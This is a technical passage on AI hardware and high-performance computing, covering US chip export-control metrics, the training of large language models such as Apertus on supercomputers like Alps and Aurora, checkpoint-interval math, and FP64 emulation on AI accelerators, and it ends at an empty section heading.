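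**Bit length and links.** In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes US export controls, introduced a measure that multiplied a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of each operation. The rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and could also exchange at least 600 GB/s with other chips, counting both directions. The A100 met both conditions, with a score of 312 × 16, or 4,992, and exactly 600 GB/s.

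Multiplying a chip's rate by the format's bit length largely removes the advantage of quoting a shorter format. A B200 scores 36,000 in BF16, FP8 or FP4, because its rate doubles each time the bit length halves.

The same rule defined a supercomputer as a system that delivers at least 100 petaFLOP/s in FP64, or 200 petaFLOP/s in FP32, within a volume of 41,600 cubic feet or less. Regulators kept a 64-bit measure for whole machines while dropping it for AI chips.

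NVIDIA responded with the A800 and H800, which matched the peak arithmetic rates of the A100 and H100 in AI formats but had links of only 400 GB/s.

**Total processing performance.** In October 2023 the agency dropped the condition on links and adopted two formulas:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

performance density = TPP / die area in mm²

MacTOPS is the peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. The factor of 2 in the TPP formula counts the multiplication and the addition separately. The rule uses dense rates and the number format that gives the highest TPP. The main tier covers data-center chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. A lower tier starts at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Without a density limit, a buyer could get around the TPP threshold by combining many small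 chips. For Rubin, the table uses NVIDIA's revised specifications of late October 2026, which lowered the link speed from 3,600 to 3,000 GB/s.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Links, both directions (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2.04 | 600 |
| H800 | 15,840 | 3.35 | 400 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 900 |
| H200 | 15,840 | 4.8 | 900 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8 | 1,800 |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 19.2 | 3,000 |

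NVIDIA designed the H20 to stay just under these thresholds. It has 15% of the H100's arithmetic rate but more memory bandwidth, so it is much slower at training and prefill but faster at decode for a single user, which a rule based only on arithmetic does not account for. With Llama 3 70B at 8 bits, the limit for single-user decode is 57 tokens per second on an H20 and 48 on an H100.

Regulators have since added limits on memory. A December 2024 rule covers separately sold HBM stacks that deliver more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre, and an HBM3 stack delivers about 7. In April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a license to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched the H20's memory or link bandwidth. The government agreed to grant licenses that summer.

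A January 2026 rule allows case-by-case review of exports to China for chips with both a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6.5 TB/s. The H200 qualifies, while the B200 exceeds both limits. A chip at the bandwidth limit could generate at most 93 tokens per second when running Llama 3 70B for one user, about a third of Rubin's 274.

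## Training models on machines built for simulation

The companies that built the first large AI clusters borrowed much of the design from supercomputing. A large model can therefore train on a supercomputer, though usually only after months of engineering.

### What AI clusters took from supercomputing

In the 1990s, supercomputer programmers agreed on the Message Passing Interface (MPI), a standard that includes collective operations such as all-reduce, all-gather and reduce-scatter. NVIDIA modelled its communication library, NCCL, on these operations. In a classic MPI program, the CPU calls the library and often waits for it to finish. NCCL runs each collective operation as a GPU kernel, in a queue the GPU can coordinate with its arithmetic, so communication can overlap with computation. NVIDIA could leave out most of MPI because training needs only a few communication patterns.

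Remote direct memory access (RDMA) became common in supercomputers with InfiniBand. AI builders used it to let network adapters read data from GPU memory without first copying it to the CPU's memory. Many also ran RDMA over Ethernet, which cloud companies already knew how to operate.

**Liquid cooling.** Cray cooled supercomputers with liquid in the 1980s. Cloud companies at first put AI servers in ordinary air-cooled buildings and switched to liquid when they began packing 72 GPUs into a rack. Public supercomputing centres kept refining liquid cooling. In the H100 partition of the French supercomputer Jean Zay, water enters at 30°C and leaves at 36°C, and some of the heat warms nearby buildings, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026).

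Lustre, the best-known parallel file system, can spread a file over many storage servers so that thousands of processes can use it at once. Simulations mostly write large results in sequence, while training also reads small pieces of text in random order, so builders of AI machines rely more on flash storage.

Slurm, a batch scheduler from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, holds jobs in a queue and gives each one a set of servers for a limited time. Many AI companies use it too, but they may give one job most of a cluster for weeks. For services that must run continuously, such as inference, they often prefer Kubernetes, which comes from cloud computing.

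Long simulations regularly save their state, a practice called checkpointing, so that they can resume after a failure. AI builders shortened the pause for each save by first copying the state to CPU memory, then writing it to disk while training continues.

### Porting the software

Apertus, a pair of open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, is the best-documented case of large-model training on a general-purpose supercomputer. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released the models in September 2025. They trained both on Alps, which has 10,752 GH200 chips, each combining an H100-class GPU with a CPU. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes the work from the centre's perspective.

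Most training software is written for NVIDIA GPUs, so it must be ported before it can run on machines with other chips. Frontier has AMD GPUs, and *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (2023) describes how two standard frameworks had to be adapted to AMD's software. Aurora has Intel GPUs, and *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a training library that Intel's engineers wrote for the machine. Custom kernels for the experts and a better way of dividing the optimizer data made training up to 1.71 times as fast.

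Alps has NVIDIA GPUs, but it still needed months of repairs. A bug in the Linux kernel often crashed servers during long runs. Developers had fixed the bug in 2022, but the newest kernel CSCS had validated still contained it. The operating system also stored copies of recently read files in the GPUs' HBM and failed to clear them, so training ran out of memory. CSCS began checking that at least 90% of each GPU's memory was free before a job could use that GPU.

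When the team later ran reinforcement learning on Alps, two programs on the same server occasionally chose the same network port. The chance of this happening was about 0.6% in a small test but 78% on 256 servers, which made long jobs impractical until engineers fixed the software.

The GH200 reserves much of its power budget for memory by default, which suits many simulations. Large matrix products are compute-bound, so CSCS let users lower the memory's clock speed and raise that of the arithmetic units. Training became faster within the same power limit.

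### Fitting the model to the network

On most traditional supercomputers, the fastest links connect only the four to eight GPUs within a server. The links between servers are also slower than in AI clusters. Alps and JUPITER, a German machine with 23,536 GH200 chips, provide each GPU with 25 GB/s each way, half as much as in a typical H100 server. According to *AERIS* (2025), an Aurora server has eight 25 GB/s network connections for six GPUs, or about 33 GB/s per GPU.

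Engineers therefore keep the most demanding data exchanges inside the server. The Apertus team split each layer across a server's four GPUs and used pipeline and data parallelism between servers. Each GPU on Aurora consists of two tiles that software treats as separate GPUs. Vooturi and colleagues divided the experts among a server's 12 tiles and placed groups of layers on different servers.

Data parallelism can work well over the slower links. If 32 GPUs share a copy of Llama 3 70B, each holds 4.4 GB of gradients, and an all-reduce takes about 0.35 seconds at 25 GB/s. A training step of the similarly sized Apertus model took 5.7 seconds on 4,096 GPUs, which left plenty of time to overlap such an exchange with computation.

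Sharding needs more care because it sends weights as well as gradients. *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (2025) divided models of 10 and 20 billion parameters at three levels that matched the links inside Frontier's servers. This reduced traffic between servers and made throughput 70.7% higher than with ZeRO++, an existing method with the same aim. The tests used up to 192 GPUs, so they do not show whether the gain holds on thousands.

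The collectives also need tuning for the particular network. On Alps, training sent gradients in many small groups, and the latency of each exchange added up, so combining them into fewer, larger messages helped. CSCS and its suppliers also found that small control messages were delayed behind bulk data on the Slingshot network, and gave them a separate traffic class. On Aurora, sending every token to all the tiles that shared the experts was faster than sending it only where it was needed. This all-gather moved more data, but Intel's library handled its regular pattern better.

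*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that throughput on 256 servers sometimes fell to about a tenth of its normal level, but only after the job had restarted from a checkpoint. The cause was a limit on how many memory regions the network software could keep registered.

### Feeding the data

Training text takes up little bandwidth. The Apertus data filled 63 TB, or about 4 bytes per token. At 3 million tokens per second, training required about 12 MB/s, less than a single hard disk can deliver.

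Storage was nevertheless a main cause of uneven speed. Thousands of processes made small reads from a file system shared with other users. The team moved the training data to flash storage and kept the checkpoints, which are large and accessed sequentially, on hard disks. Some problems reappeared with the 8B model because it processed tokens faster and so read data faster, even on fewer servers.

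Starting a job can strain storage more than running it. Every server needs a 20 GB container image that holds all the software, and every GPU needs its part of the model. CSCS spread the image over many storage servers. For reinforcement learning on Alps and for training on Aurora, engineers had one process read the model and send it to the others over the network.

### Setting the checkpoint interval

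Saving often wastes time on checkpoints, while saving rarely loses more work when something fails. Suppose a checkpoint takes C seconds, the program saves one every T seconds, and the machine fails once every M seconds on average. Checkpoints take up a fraction C/T of the time. A failure strikes halfway through an interval on average and destroys T/2 seconds of work, which is a fraction T/(2M) of the time. The total loss is

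loss = C/T + T/(2M)

The loss is smallest where its derivative with respect to T, −C/T² + 1/(2M), equals zero:

T = √(2CM)

John Young published this formula in 1974. It assumes that a checkpoint takes much less time than the average gap between failures, and John Daly later refined it for cases where that is not true.

Take Llama 3 70B on 4,096 H100s. In 54 days of training the larger Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, or one for every 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, 4,096 GPUs would fail every 12.2 hours, so M is about 44,000 seconds. The weights, master copy and optimizer data come to 980 GB, which takes 20 seconds to save at 50 GB/s. The best interval is

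T = √(2 × 20 × 44,000) ≈ 1,330 seconds

or about 22 minutes, and the loss is 3%. If each restart takes ten minutes, that adds another 1.4%. With four times as many GPUs and the same checkpoint time, failures would come four times as often, the interval would halve and the 3% would double.

The Apertus team saved a checkpoint every 250 steps, or about every 24 minutes on 4,096 GPUs. *Apertus* (2025) attributes this choice to the Young/Daly formula, assuming that a checkpoint takes a few seconds and a failure occurs every few hours. Five seconds and four hours would give an interval of six minutes, so the team saved less often than these rough figures suggest. Checkpointing may have delayed training by more than the pause itself, because writing a checkpoint in the background also slowed training slightly.

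Checkpoints are also large. A full one for the 70B model is about 1.2 TB, roughly 90% of it optimizer data. The Apertus 1.5 team kept full checkpoints only at the end of each training phase and reduced the others to the weights, at 132 GB each. On Aurora, the software alternates between two full checkpoints, so a failure during saving cannot destroy the only good copy.

### Getting time on a shared machine

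A supercomputer's scheduler normally ends every job after a fixed time, often a day. A training run lasts for months, so it has to run as a chain of jobs. Each Apertus job queued the next one, and Slurm kept the two from running at once. A few minutes before the time limit, Slurm signaled the program to save a last checkpoint. CSCS also extended the limit to 48 hours and set aside extra servers to replace any that failed. Vooturi and colleagues automated this replacement on Aurora. Their software also detects servers that keep running but produce invalid numbers, which could otherwise spread to the weights and the checkpoints.

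Training jobs have to share the machine with other users. While Apertus 1.5 was training, another project took over all of Alps for about two weeks, and the team could train only at night and on weekends. The three main training phases of the 70B model ran as 101 separate segments averaging about seven hours each. Xu and colleagues found that startup, checkpoints and stalls before failures reduced the speed over the whole run to roughly 30% below the sustained speed, equivalent to leaving about 600 of 2,048 GPUs idle.

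Jobs that share a network can also slow each other down. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) measured this by running several jobs side by side on six systems. On JUPITER, neighbouring jobs slowed Llama 3 70B by about 15% on average when the scheduler scattered its servers, but by 5% when the scheduler kept blocks of four servers on the same switch. On Leonardo, an older Italian machine, a mixture-of-experts model on about 1,000 GPUs slowed by 65% on average when its servers were spread over more than ten groups of switches. In an NVIDIA rack of 72 GPUs, slowdowns almost never exceeded 1.5%.

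These figures probably overstate the effect on real training. The benchmark sends real messages but replaces the arithmetic with pauses based on the chips' peak rates. A real program took about 2.5 times as long on one server of LUMI, a Finnish machine, so it would have spent a smaller share of its time communicating.

### What the training runs achieved

The early Frontier studies showed that supercomputers could run very large models, but none of them included training one to completion. The 2023 study developed training recipes for models with 175 billion and 1 trillion parameters. The larger model needs at least 14 TB of memory, or about 220 of Frontier's 64 GB half-GPUs. Throughput per GPU stayed constant as the team added GPUs and enlarged the batch in proportion. But the study warned that very large batches could make training diverge, which would limit how much of the machine one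 model could use.

*Comparative Study of Large Language Model Architectures on Frontier* (2024) trained smaller models for materials science. The developers considered Frontier's network limited compared with those of AI machines, so they used large batches to communicate less often. They chose an optimizer that adjusts update sizes separately for each layer to keep the large batches from reducing model quality.

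The full training run of the 70B Apertus model processed 15 trillion tokens on 2,048 to 4,096 GPUs and used about 6 million GPU-hours. At the largest scale, each GPU handled 723 tokens per second, or 33% of its BF16 peak if attention computation counts as useful work. At that speed, the run would take 59 days, but the team's realistic estimate is 90 days including overheads, which lowers the average to 21% of peak.

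On Aurora, Vooturi and colleagues trained a 7B mixture-of-experts model on 4 trillion tokens. It averaged 67.0 on nine benchmarks, compared with 68.5 for a similar model from the Allen Institute for AI that was trained on about 30% more data. Their 220B model is weaker evidence because they stopped training it after 100 billion tokens. They scaled its training from 384 to 12,288 tiles, about a tenth of the machine, and kept around 90% of the speed per tile. This doesn't show that the training was fast, because a slow program can scale equally well and they do not report utilization.

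Results for smaller models vary widely. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) reports 320 to 395 teraFLOP/s per GPU on H100-class European supercomputers, including JUPITER, for all but its smallest model. *Mecellem Models* (2026), which adapted existing models to Turkish law on Spain's MareNostrum 5, reports about half that rate.

For comparison, *Cosmos 3* (2026) reports 23% and 30% for two NVIDIA models on Blackwell GPUs. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21% on B300s, or 18% including the slow period after each restart. Meta reported 38% to 43% for Llama 3 405B.

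| Machine | Model | GPUs | Tokens | Share of BF16 peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier (2023) | 1T | thousands | speed tests | 32% |
| Alps (2025) | Apertus 70B | up to 4,096 | 15 trillion | 33% |
| Alps (2026) | Apertus 1.5 70B | 2,048 | 2 trillion more | 20–33% |
| Aurora (2026) | Mula 7B mixture of experts | 1,536 | 4 trillion | not reported |
| JUPITER and similar (2025) | Small reference models | hundreds | up to 1 trillion | 32–40% |
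| MareNostrum 5 (2026) | Qwen3 1.7B and 4B | not stated | further training | 19–21% |
| Meta's H100 cluster (2024) | Llama 3 405B | up to 16,384 | 15 trillion | 38–43% |
| GB200 cluster (2026) | Cosmos 3 Super | 2,048 | speed test | 30% |
| B300 cluster (2026) | Beam | not stated | full run | 21% |

The supercomputers are in about the same range as the AI clusters. The comparison is rough because the models differ and only some of the figures count attention. Some nominal peaks are also less realistic than others. Alps limits each GH200 to 660 watts, so its GPUs cannot reach their nominal peak.

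In absolute terms, the newer chips performed more operations per second. Beam's 21% utilization comes to about 470 teraFLOP/s per GPU and the larger Cosmos model's 30% to 673, compared with 325 for Apertus. Supercomputers lose more performance to older chips and to interruptions than to poor utilization while a job is running.

### Machines bought for both uses

Public laboratories now plan for AI when they order a supercomputer. In May 2025, the US Department of Energy announced Doudna, a supercomputer that Dell is building with NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. It is meant to let about 11,000 researchers run simulations, train models and analyze experimental data as it arrives.

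In October 2025, the department announced two machines with AMD chips for Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Lux is primarily an AI machine and uses MI355X GPUs, which AMD already sold to AI companies. Discovery will succeed Frontier and serve both AI and simulation, using MI430X GPUs that retain strong FP64 performance. Lux was due within about six months, while Discovery is due in 2028 and should open to users in 2029. In an unusual arrangement for a national laboratory, the companies provide the machines and much of the capital, the department hosts the machines, and both sides share the computing time.

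JUPITER is Europe's clearest example. Its owners designed it for both numerical and AI applications, according to *4D Parallelism Unlocks Exascale Bayesian Neural Networks for High-Fidelity Atmospheric Modeling* (2026). The paper describes training neural networks for weather on JUPITER, with access to about 5,200 of its 5,884 servers. Its GH200 chips suit both uses because they have fast FP64 units and fast BF16 matrix units. JUPITER reaches 1 exaFLOP/s on HPL and has a BF16 peak of 23 exaFLOP/s.

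### Shared or separate machines

The best argument for sharing a machine is that few public institutions train large models all the time. The whole Apertus 1.5 project received 9 million GPU-hours, about a tenth of what Alps can provide in a year. When the team needed more GPUs to meet a deadline, CSCS could temporarily reassign servers from other users. A dedicated cluster would have had to be large enough for such peaks from the start, and it would then often have needed other work to fill it.

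Sharing a machine also helps researchers who combine simulation and AI. They can, for example, train a weather model on simulation results without moving the data to another site. There is also a commercial reason to share, because scientific computing is a smaller market than AI, as Hanindhito and colleagues point out. A laboratory that buys the same chips as AI companies benefits from designs and software that those companies have largely paid for.

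But one large model can crowd out other users on a smaller machine. Lucie 7B, a French language model, used about 5% of the yearly capacity of Jean Zay's H100 partition. Apertus 70B would have used nearly half. AI projects can also disrupt other users in unexpected ways. While the Apertus 1.5 team was downloading images from the web, internet providers blacklisted an address that the whole centre shared. The team had to pause and build a filter.

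A separate machine avoids these conflicts, and its operators can choose chips with less FP64 hardware, connect more GPUs with fast links and replace the chips sooner. Some interruptions remain. Restarts alone lowered Beam's average utilization by about a seventh, so only part of the 30% that Apertus 1.5 lost was due to sharing.

CSCS has compromised by dividing Alps into several virtual clusters. The AI group can change its drivers and system settings without affecting the weather forecasters, and servers can move between groups. But the groups still compete for the same storage and network, which caused much of the trouble with Apertus.

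A laboratory that trains a large model once a year is probably better off buying a machine that it also uses for simulation, if it can reserve a large block of servers for months. A laboratory that trains continuously has a stronger case for a separate AI machine. Oak Ridge will be able to compare the two approaches at one site, with Lux mainly for AI and Discovery for both AI and simulation.

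## Running double-precision simulations on AI accelerators

A laboratory that buys one machine for both AI and simulation has to run its simulations on GPUs designed mainly for AI. How well this works depends on the speed of the GPU's FP64 circuits (its native FP64 rate) and on how much of the program consists of large matrix products.

### Native FP64 by generation

The table gives peak native rates in teraFLOP/s. The figures for the first three GPUs come from NVIDIA's *GEMM-based Emulation in cuEST*.

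| GPU | Most FP64 code | Dense matrix products |
|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 8 | 8 |
| A100 (2020) | 10 | 20 |
| H200 (2024) | 34 | 67 |
| B200 (2024) | 40 | 40 |
| B300 (2025) | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Rubin (2026) | 33 | 33 |

NVIDIA gave up almost all of the B300's FP64 rate in favour of faster FP4 arithmetic, then restored most of it in Rubin. The B300 has the same memory bandwidth as the B200. The heat simulation's grid update performs about 0.5 operations per byte, so this bandwidth would allow it to run at 4 teraFLOP/s, but the B300's FP64 units limit it to 1.3 teraFLOP/s.

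AMD made a similar choice with its AI-oriented MI455X, which has 23.3 TB/s of bandwidth and only 5 teraFLOP/s of FP64. For *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (2026), Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues at AMD profiled 131 kernels from 11 scientific applications and benchmarks on the older MI355X, where memory bandwidth limits most of them. They estimate that about 50 of the kernels would become compute-bound on Rubin and about 100 on the MI455X. The Rubin estimate assumes 22 TB/s of bandwidth, and slightly fewer kernels would be compute-bound at the 19.2 TB/s that NVIDIA now lists.

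Tests of complete programs confirm the B300's weakness in FP64. Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026), in *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, ran scientific codes on both Blackwell chips at the University of Chicago. The main kernel of Quantum ESPRESSO, a materials code that needs FP64 throughout, took 16 times as long on a B300 as on a B200. The B200's peak FP64 rate is about 30 times the B300's, which suggests that FP64 arithmetic was not the only limit on the B200. The B200 ran the kernel 2.6 times as fast as an A100, a GPU from 2020, so the B300 took about six times as long as the A100. LAMMPS, which simulates the motion of atoms, ran 2.6 to 2.7 times slower in FP64 on a B300 than on an H200.

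### Keeping FP64 or using less of it

The simplest solution is to run FP64 programs on a GPU with enough native FP64, such as a B200 or an H200. Nobody has to change the code or check whether the answers are still right. A centre that already owns B300s can send its FP64 jobs to older GPUs and keep the B300s for AI.

Some programs don't need FP64. GROMACS, which simulates proteins and other molecules, uses FP32 throughout, and Zand and colleagues found that its speeds on the B200 and B300 were within 1% of each other. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts also produces its daily forecasts in FP32. On a B300, the heat simulation with a billion cells and a million time steps would take at least 17 minutes in FP32, compared with 115 in FP64, because the FP32 units can process numbers as fast as the memory supplies them and each number takes up half as many bytes.

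The programmer then has to manage rounding errors. Storing each temperature as a deviation from 300 degrees reduces the subtraction errors described earlier. Cells at 300.0001 and 300.0002 degrees become 0.0001 and 0.0002, and FP32 represents their difference almost exactly. For long sums, Kahan summation stores the part lost to rounding in a second variable and adds it back at the next step. Neither method helps if the simulated process amplifies small errors, so researchers have to compare the results with an FP64 run before they switch to FP32.

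### Iterative refinement

Many simulations solve large systems of linear equations, Ax = b. Iterative refinement does most of this work in a short format and then corrects the answer:

1. Factor the matrix A in low precision, and use the factors to find a rough solution x.
2. Compute the residual r = b − Ax in FP64. It measures how far x is from satisfying the equations.
3. Use the same low-precision factors to solve Ad = r for a correction d.
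4. Add d to x, and repeat from step 2 until the residual is small enough.

The equation 7x = 3 shows why this works. Suppose low precision gives 1/7 as 0.14 instead of 0.142857. The rough solution is 3 × 0.14 = 0.42. Its residual is 3 − 7 × 0.42 = 0.06, so the correction is 0.06 × 0.14 = 0.0084 and the improved solution is 0.4284. Another round gives 0.428568, close to the true answer of 0.428571. Each round multiplies the error by 1 − 7 × 0.14, or 0.02.

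Refinement adds little computation because factoring the matrix for n equations takes about (2/3)n³ operations, while each round of refinement takes about 4n². For 10,000 equations, twelve rounds add less than 1% to the operation count. The HPL-MxP benchmark uses refinement.

**When it fails.** If the low-precision value of 1/7 were 0.30, each round would multiply the error by 1 − 2.1 = −1.1, and the solution would get steadily worse. For a matrix, the factor is roughly

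error after a round / error before it ≈ κ × u

where u is the relative rounding error of the short format. The condition number κ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, divided by the smallest. A matrix with a high condition number is called ill-conditioned, and tiny changes in it can change the solution a lot.

Refinement converges only if κ × u is less than 1, which allows condition numbers up to about 250 in BF16, 2,000 in FP16 and 17 million in FP32. The practical limits are lower because rounding errors also build up when a large matrix is factored. For example, a researcher might solve directly for the steady temperatures in the heated block instead of computing every step on the way. On a grid with 1,000 cells along each side, the equations have a condition number of about 400,000, so refinement should converge with FP32 but probably not with FP16.

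FP16 can also fail because some numbers exceed its maximum of 65,504, though scaling the equations often prevents this. When refinement stalls, the program can factor the matrix again in a higher-precision format. It can also keep the low-precision factors and use them in a more robust iterative method such as GMRES, which converges for many matrices on which plain refinement fails.

Refinement does not help the ordinary heat simulation, which applies a formula at each step instead of solving equations and so has no residual to correct.

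### Emulation by slicing

Emulation keeps the program's algorithm and replaces only the arithmetic. *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes it as representing each high-precision number with several lower-precision ones. The matrix units are so much faster in low-precision formats that they can perform dozens of low-precision products in less time than the FP64 units need for one FP64 product.

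Katsuhisa Ozaki and colleagues published the original method for matrices, now called Ozaki-I, in 2012. It works like long multiplication. Suppose a machine can multiply only single digits and needs 123 × 45. It splits the numbers into the digits 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5 and multiplies every digit of one by every digit of the other. Each product then goes in its proper place:

4,000 + 500 + 800 + 100 + 120 + 15 = 5,535

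For two FP64 matrices A and B, the software:

1. finds the largest number in each row of A and each column of B, and scales the others to the same exponent, which turns every number into a long integer;
2. cuts each integer into slices short enough for 8-bit integers (INT8);
3. multiplies the slices of A by the slices of B on the matrix units, which add up the products exactly in 32-bit integers;
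4. shifts each result to its proper place, adds them all up in higher precision and reverses the scaling.

According to Świrydowicz and colleagues, FP64 accuracy requires seven or eight INT8 slices per matrix. With eight slices per matrix, multiplying two matrices involves 64 pairs of slices. Software can skip the pairs that affect only digits beyond FP64's precision, which leaves about 36 matrix products. *GPU acceleration of the numerical-atomic-orbital DFT code OpenMX with GEMMul8* (2026) notes that the number of products grows with the square of the number of slices, which limits the gain at full FP64 accuracy.

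### Emulation with remainders

The newer method, Ozaki-II, relies on the Chinese remainder theorem. If no two of a set of divisors, called moduli, share a factor greater than 1, the remainders of a whole number identify it uniquely, as long as the number is smaller than the product of the moduli. Ozaki-II uses about 15 moduli and needs one INT8 matrix product for each.

To compute 123 × 45 with the moduli 13, 17 and 29, the machine multiplies only remainders:

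| Modulus | Remainder of 123 | Remainder of 45 | Product | Remainder of product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 6 | 6 | 36 | 10 |
| 17 | 4 | 11 | 44 | 10 |
| 29 | 7 | 16 | 112 | 25 |

The answer must therefore leave remainders of 10, 10 and 25 when divided by 13, 17 and 29. The numbers that leave 10 when divided by both 13 and 17 are 10, 231, 452 and so on, in steps of 13 × 17 = 221. The only one of these below 13 × 17 × 29 = 6,409 that leaves 25 when divided by 29 is 10 + 25 × 221 = 5,535.

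The same steps work for whole matrices, because remainders can be added as well as multiplied. The software first scales the two matrices to integers. For each modulus, it then makes a matrix of remainders from each one and multiplies the two remainder matrices on the matrix units. Finally, it reconstructs the long integers from the results for all the moduli.

Uchino, Ozaki and Imamura (2026), in *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization*, explain how many moduli FP64 requires. An FP64 number has 53 significant bits, so the product of two has up to 106. Moduli of at most 256 have remainders that fit in 8 bits, and each modulus adds almost 8 bits to the range. Fourteen moduli cover 110 bits including the sign, which is enough in principle. Summing thousands of products requires more bits, as do rows that mix large and small numbers, so programs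 often use 15 or 16 moduli.

**From INT8 to FP8.** NVIDIA has cut INT8 rates along with FP64 rates. Uchino and colleagues list 4,500 trillion INT8 operations per second for the B200, but only 150 trillion for the B300 and 250 trillion for Rubin. If emulating one FP64 matrix product takes 14 INT8 products, a B300 could reach at most about 11 teraFLOP/s.

FP8 is still fast on these chips, but the E4M3 format can represent every whole number only from −16 to 16. Uchino and colleagues therefore split each remainder into two parts. For example, 123 = 16 × 8 − 5 and 45 = 16 × 3 − 3. Multiplying them normally takes four small products, but a trick called Karatsuba multiplication needs only three:

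- 8 × 3 = 24
- (−5) × (−3) = 15
- (8 − 5) × (3 − 3) = 0

The middle term is 0 − 24 − 15 = −39, and the total is 256 × 24 + 16 × (−39) + 15 = 5,535. Because a pair of FP8 numbers can hold larger remainders than INT8, 12 moduli are enough. Emulation then takes 36 FP8 matrix products, which limits it to 125 teraFLOP/s on a B300 and 486 teraFLOP/s on Rubin, not counting conversion time.

In *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need*, Hoefler (2026) treats these variants as one family and searches for the moduli that need the fewest matrix products in each format. The search produced an FP8 scheme with fewer products than any earlier one, the first FP6 schemes, and an FP4 scheme that provably needs the fewest products for moduli in a certain range.

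### Measured results

NVIDIA's standard matrix library, cuBLAS, has supported Ozaki-I since October 2025. It added Ozaki-II in November 2026, along with a method that computes a product of complex matrices with two real products instead of four. Programs that already call the library need no changes. NVIDIA (2026) reports these speedups over native FP64:

| Test | Rubin | GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| Real matrix product | 5.5 | 3.9 |
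| Complex matrix product | – | 5 |
| Quantum chemistry (CCSD), whole calculation | 2 | 1.4 |
| The same, with some parts in lower precision | 5 | 3.5 |
| BerkeleyGW (materials science) | 6.6 | 3.9 |

The real matrix products ran at up to 175 teraFLOP/s on Rubin and 147 on a GB200, which contains a Blackwell GPU similar to the B200. The H200 has the fastest native rate of NVIDIA's earlier GPUs, at 67 teraFLOP/s, so Rubin is about 2.6 times as fast. Rubin's INT8 rate is far too low to explain its result, which probably depends on TI16, a new number format that NVIDIA added to speed up emulation.

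The whole CCSD calculation gained less because only part of it consists of matrix products. If the matrix products ran 5.5 times as fast on Rubin and everything else took the same time, matrix products made up about 61% of the original running time. The BerkeleyGW speedup is relative to native complex products, so it may not cover the rest of the program.

An earlier test in NVIDIA's *Unlocking Tensor Core Performance with Floating Point Emulation in cuBLAS* used the server edition of the RTX PRO 6000, a GPU with little native FP64. Quantum ESPRESSO ran 1.5 times as fast when the library set the precision automatically, and nearly three times as fast with 39 bits instead of the 53 or more needed to match FP64. With 39 bits, the outputs still agreed to 12 significant digits. Emulation can speed up the matrix products that Quantum ESPRESSO depends on, so for this program Zand and colleagues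 may be too pessimistic when they say that no software update will fix the B300's weakness in FP64.

Hoefler reported the largest published speedup, up to 83-fold on the B300. GeekRadar's *How four-bit math beat native double precision by up to 83×* (2026) explains that the GPU does dozens of 4-bit multiplications to replace each double-precision one. However, the baseline is exceptionally slow. Świrydowicz and colleagues measured 1.1 teraFLOP/s for native double-precision matrix products on a GB300, which uses the same generation of GPU. 83 times that is about 91 teraFLOP/s, less than the B200 reaches with emulation.

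The AMD team's own tests make the same point. They used GEMMul8, open-source software from Japan's RIKEN research institute, with enough moduli for FP64 accuracy. Rates are in teraFLOP/s for square matrices:

| Rows and columns | B200 native | B200 INT8 | GB300 native | GB300 FP8 | MI355X native | MI355X INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 27 | 8 | 1.1 | 5 | 38 | 7 |
| 4,096 | 35 | 74 | 1.1 | 31 | 66 | 66 |
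| 16,384 | 36 | 131 | 1.1 | 64 | 69 | 124 |
| 32,768 | 36 | 127 | 1.1 | 74 | 66 | 134 |

At the largest size, the GB300 runs 67 times as fast with emulation as with native FP64, but still much slower than the B200 with emulation. On the B200 and MI355X, emulation is slower than native FP64 for small matrices. Converting the numbers takes time proportional to n² and the matrix products take time proportional to n³, so conversion and kernel launches take up most of the time when n is small. Emulation also loses more speed than native FP64 when the matrix doesn't divide evenly into hardware tiles. Going from 4,096 to 4,097 rows and columns on the MI355X lowered the native rate by less than 5% but the emulated rate by more than 25% in some cases, because each of the 12 or 16 products wastes part of a tile.

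*A Precision Emulation Approach to the GPU Acceleration* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a test by researchers at computing centres in Texas and Pittsburgh, who sell neither kind of chip, although NVIDIA gave them access to the hardware. They ran a materials code called MuST on a GB200. The code spends most of its time inverting complex matrices, which in this test had 33,750 rows and columns. High-precision emulation made the inversion 1.7 times as fast on average. With 16 moduli, the largest error in the main intermediate result was about 10⁻¹⁰ percent, no more than the usual variation between compilers or machines.

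The same study shows that checking only the total energy can miss the effects of too little precision. MuST repeats its calculation until the electron density stops changing. With 31 bits, the error in the intermediate result rose to 0.01% and the calculation never converged, yet the total energy matched FP64 in all the digits reported.

### Projections for codes limited by memory

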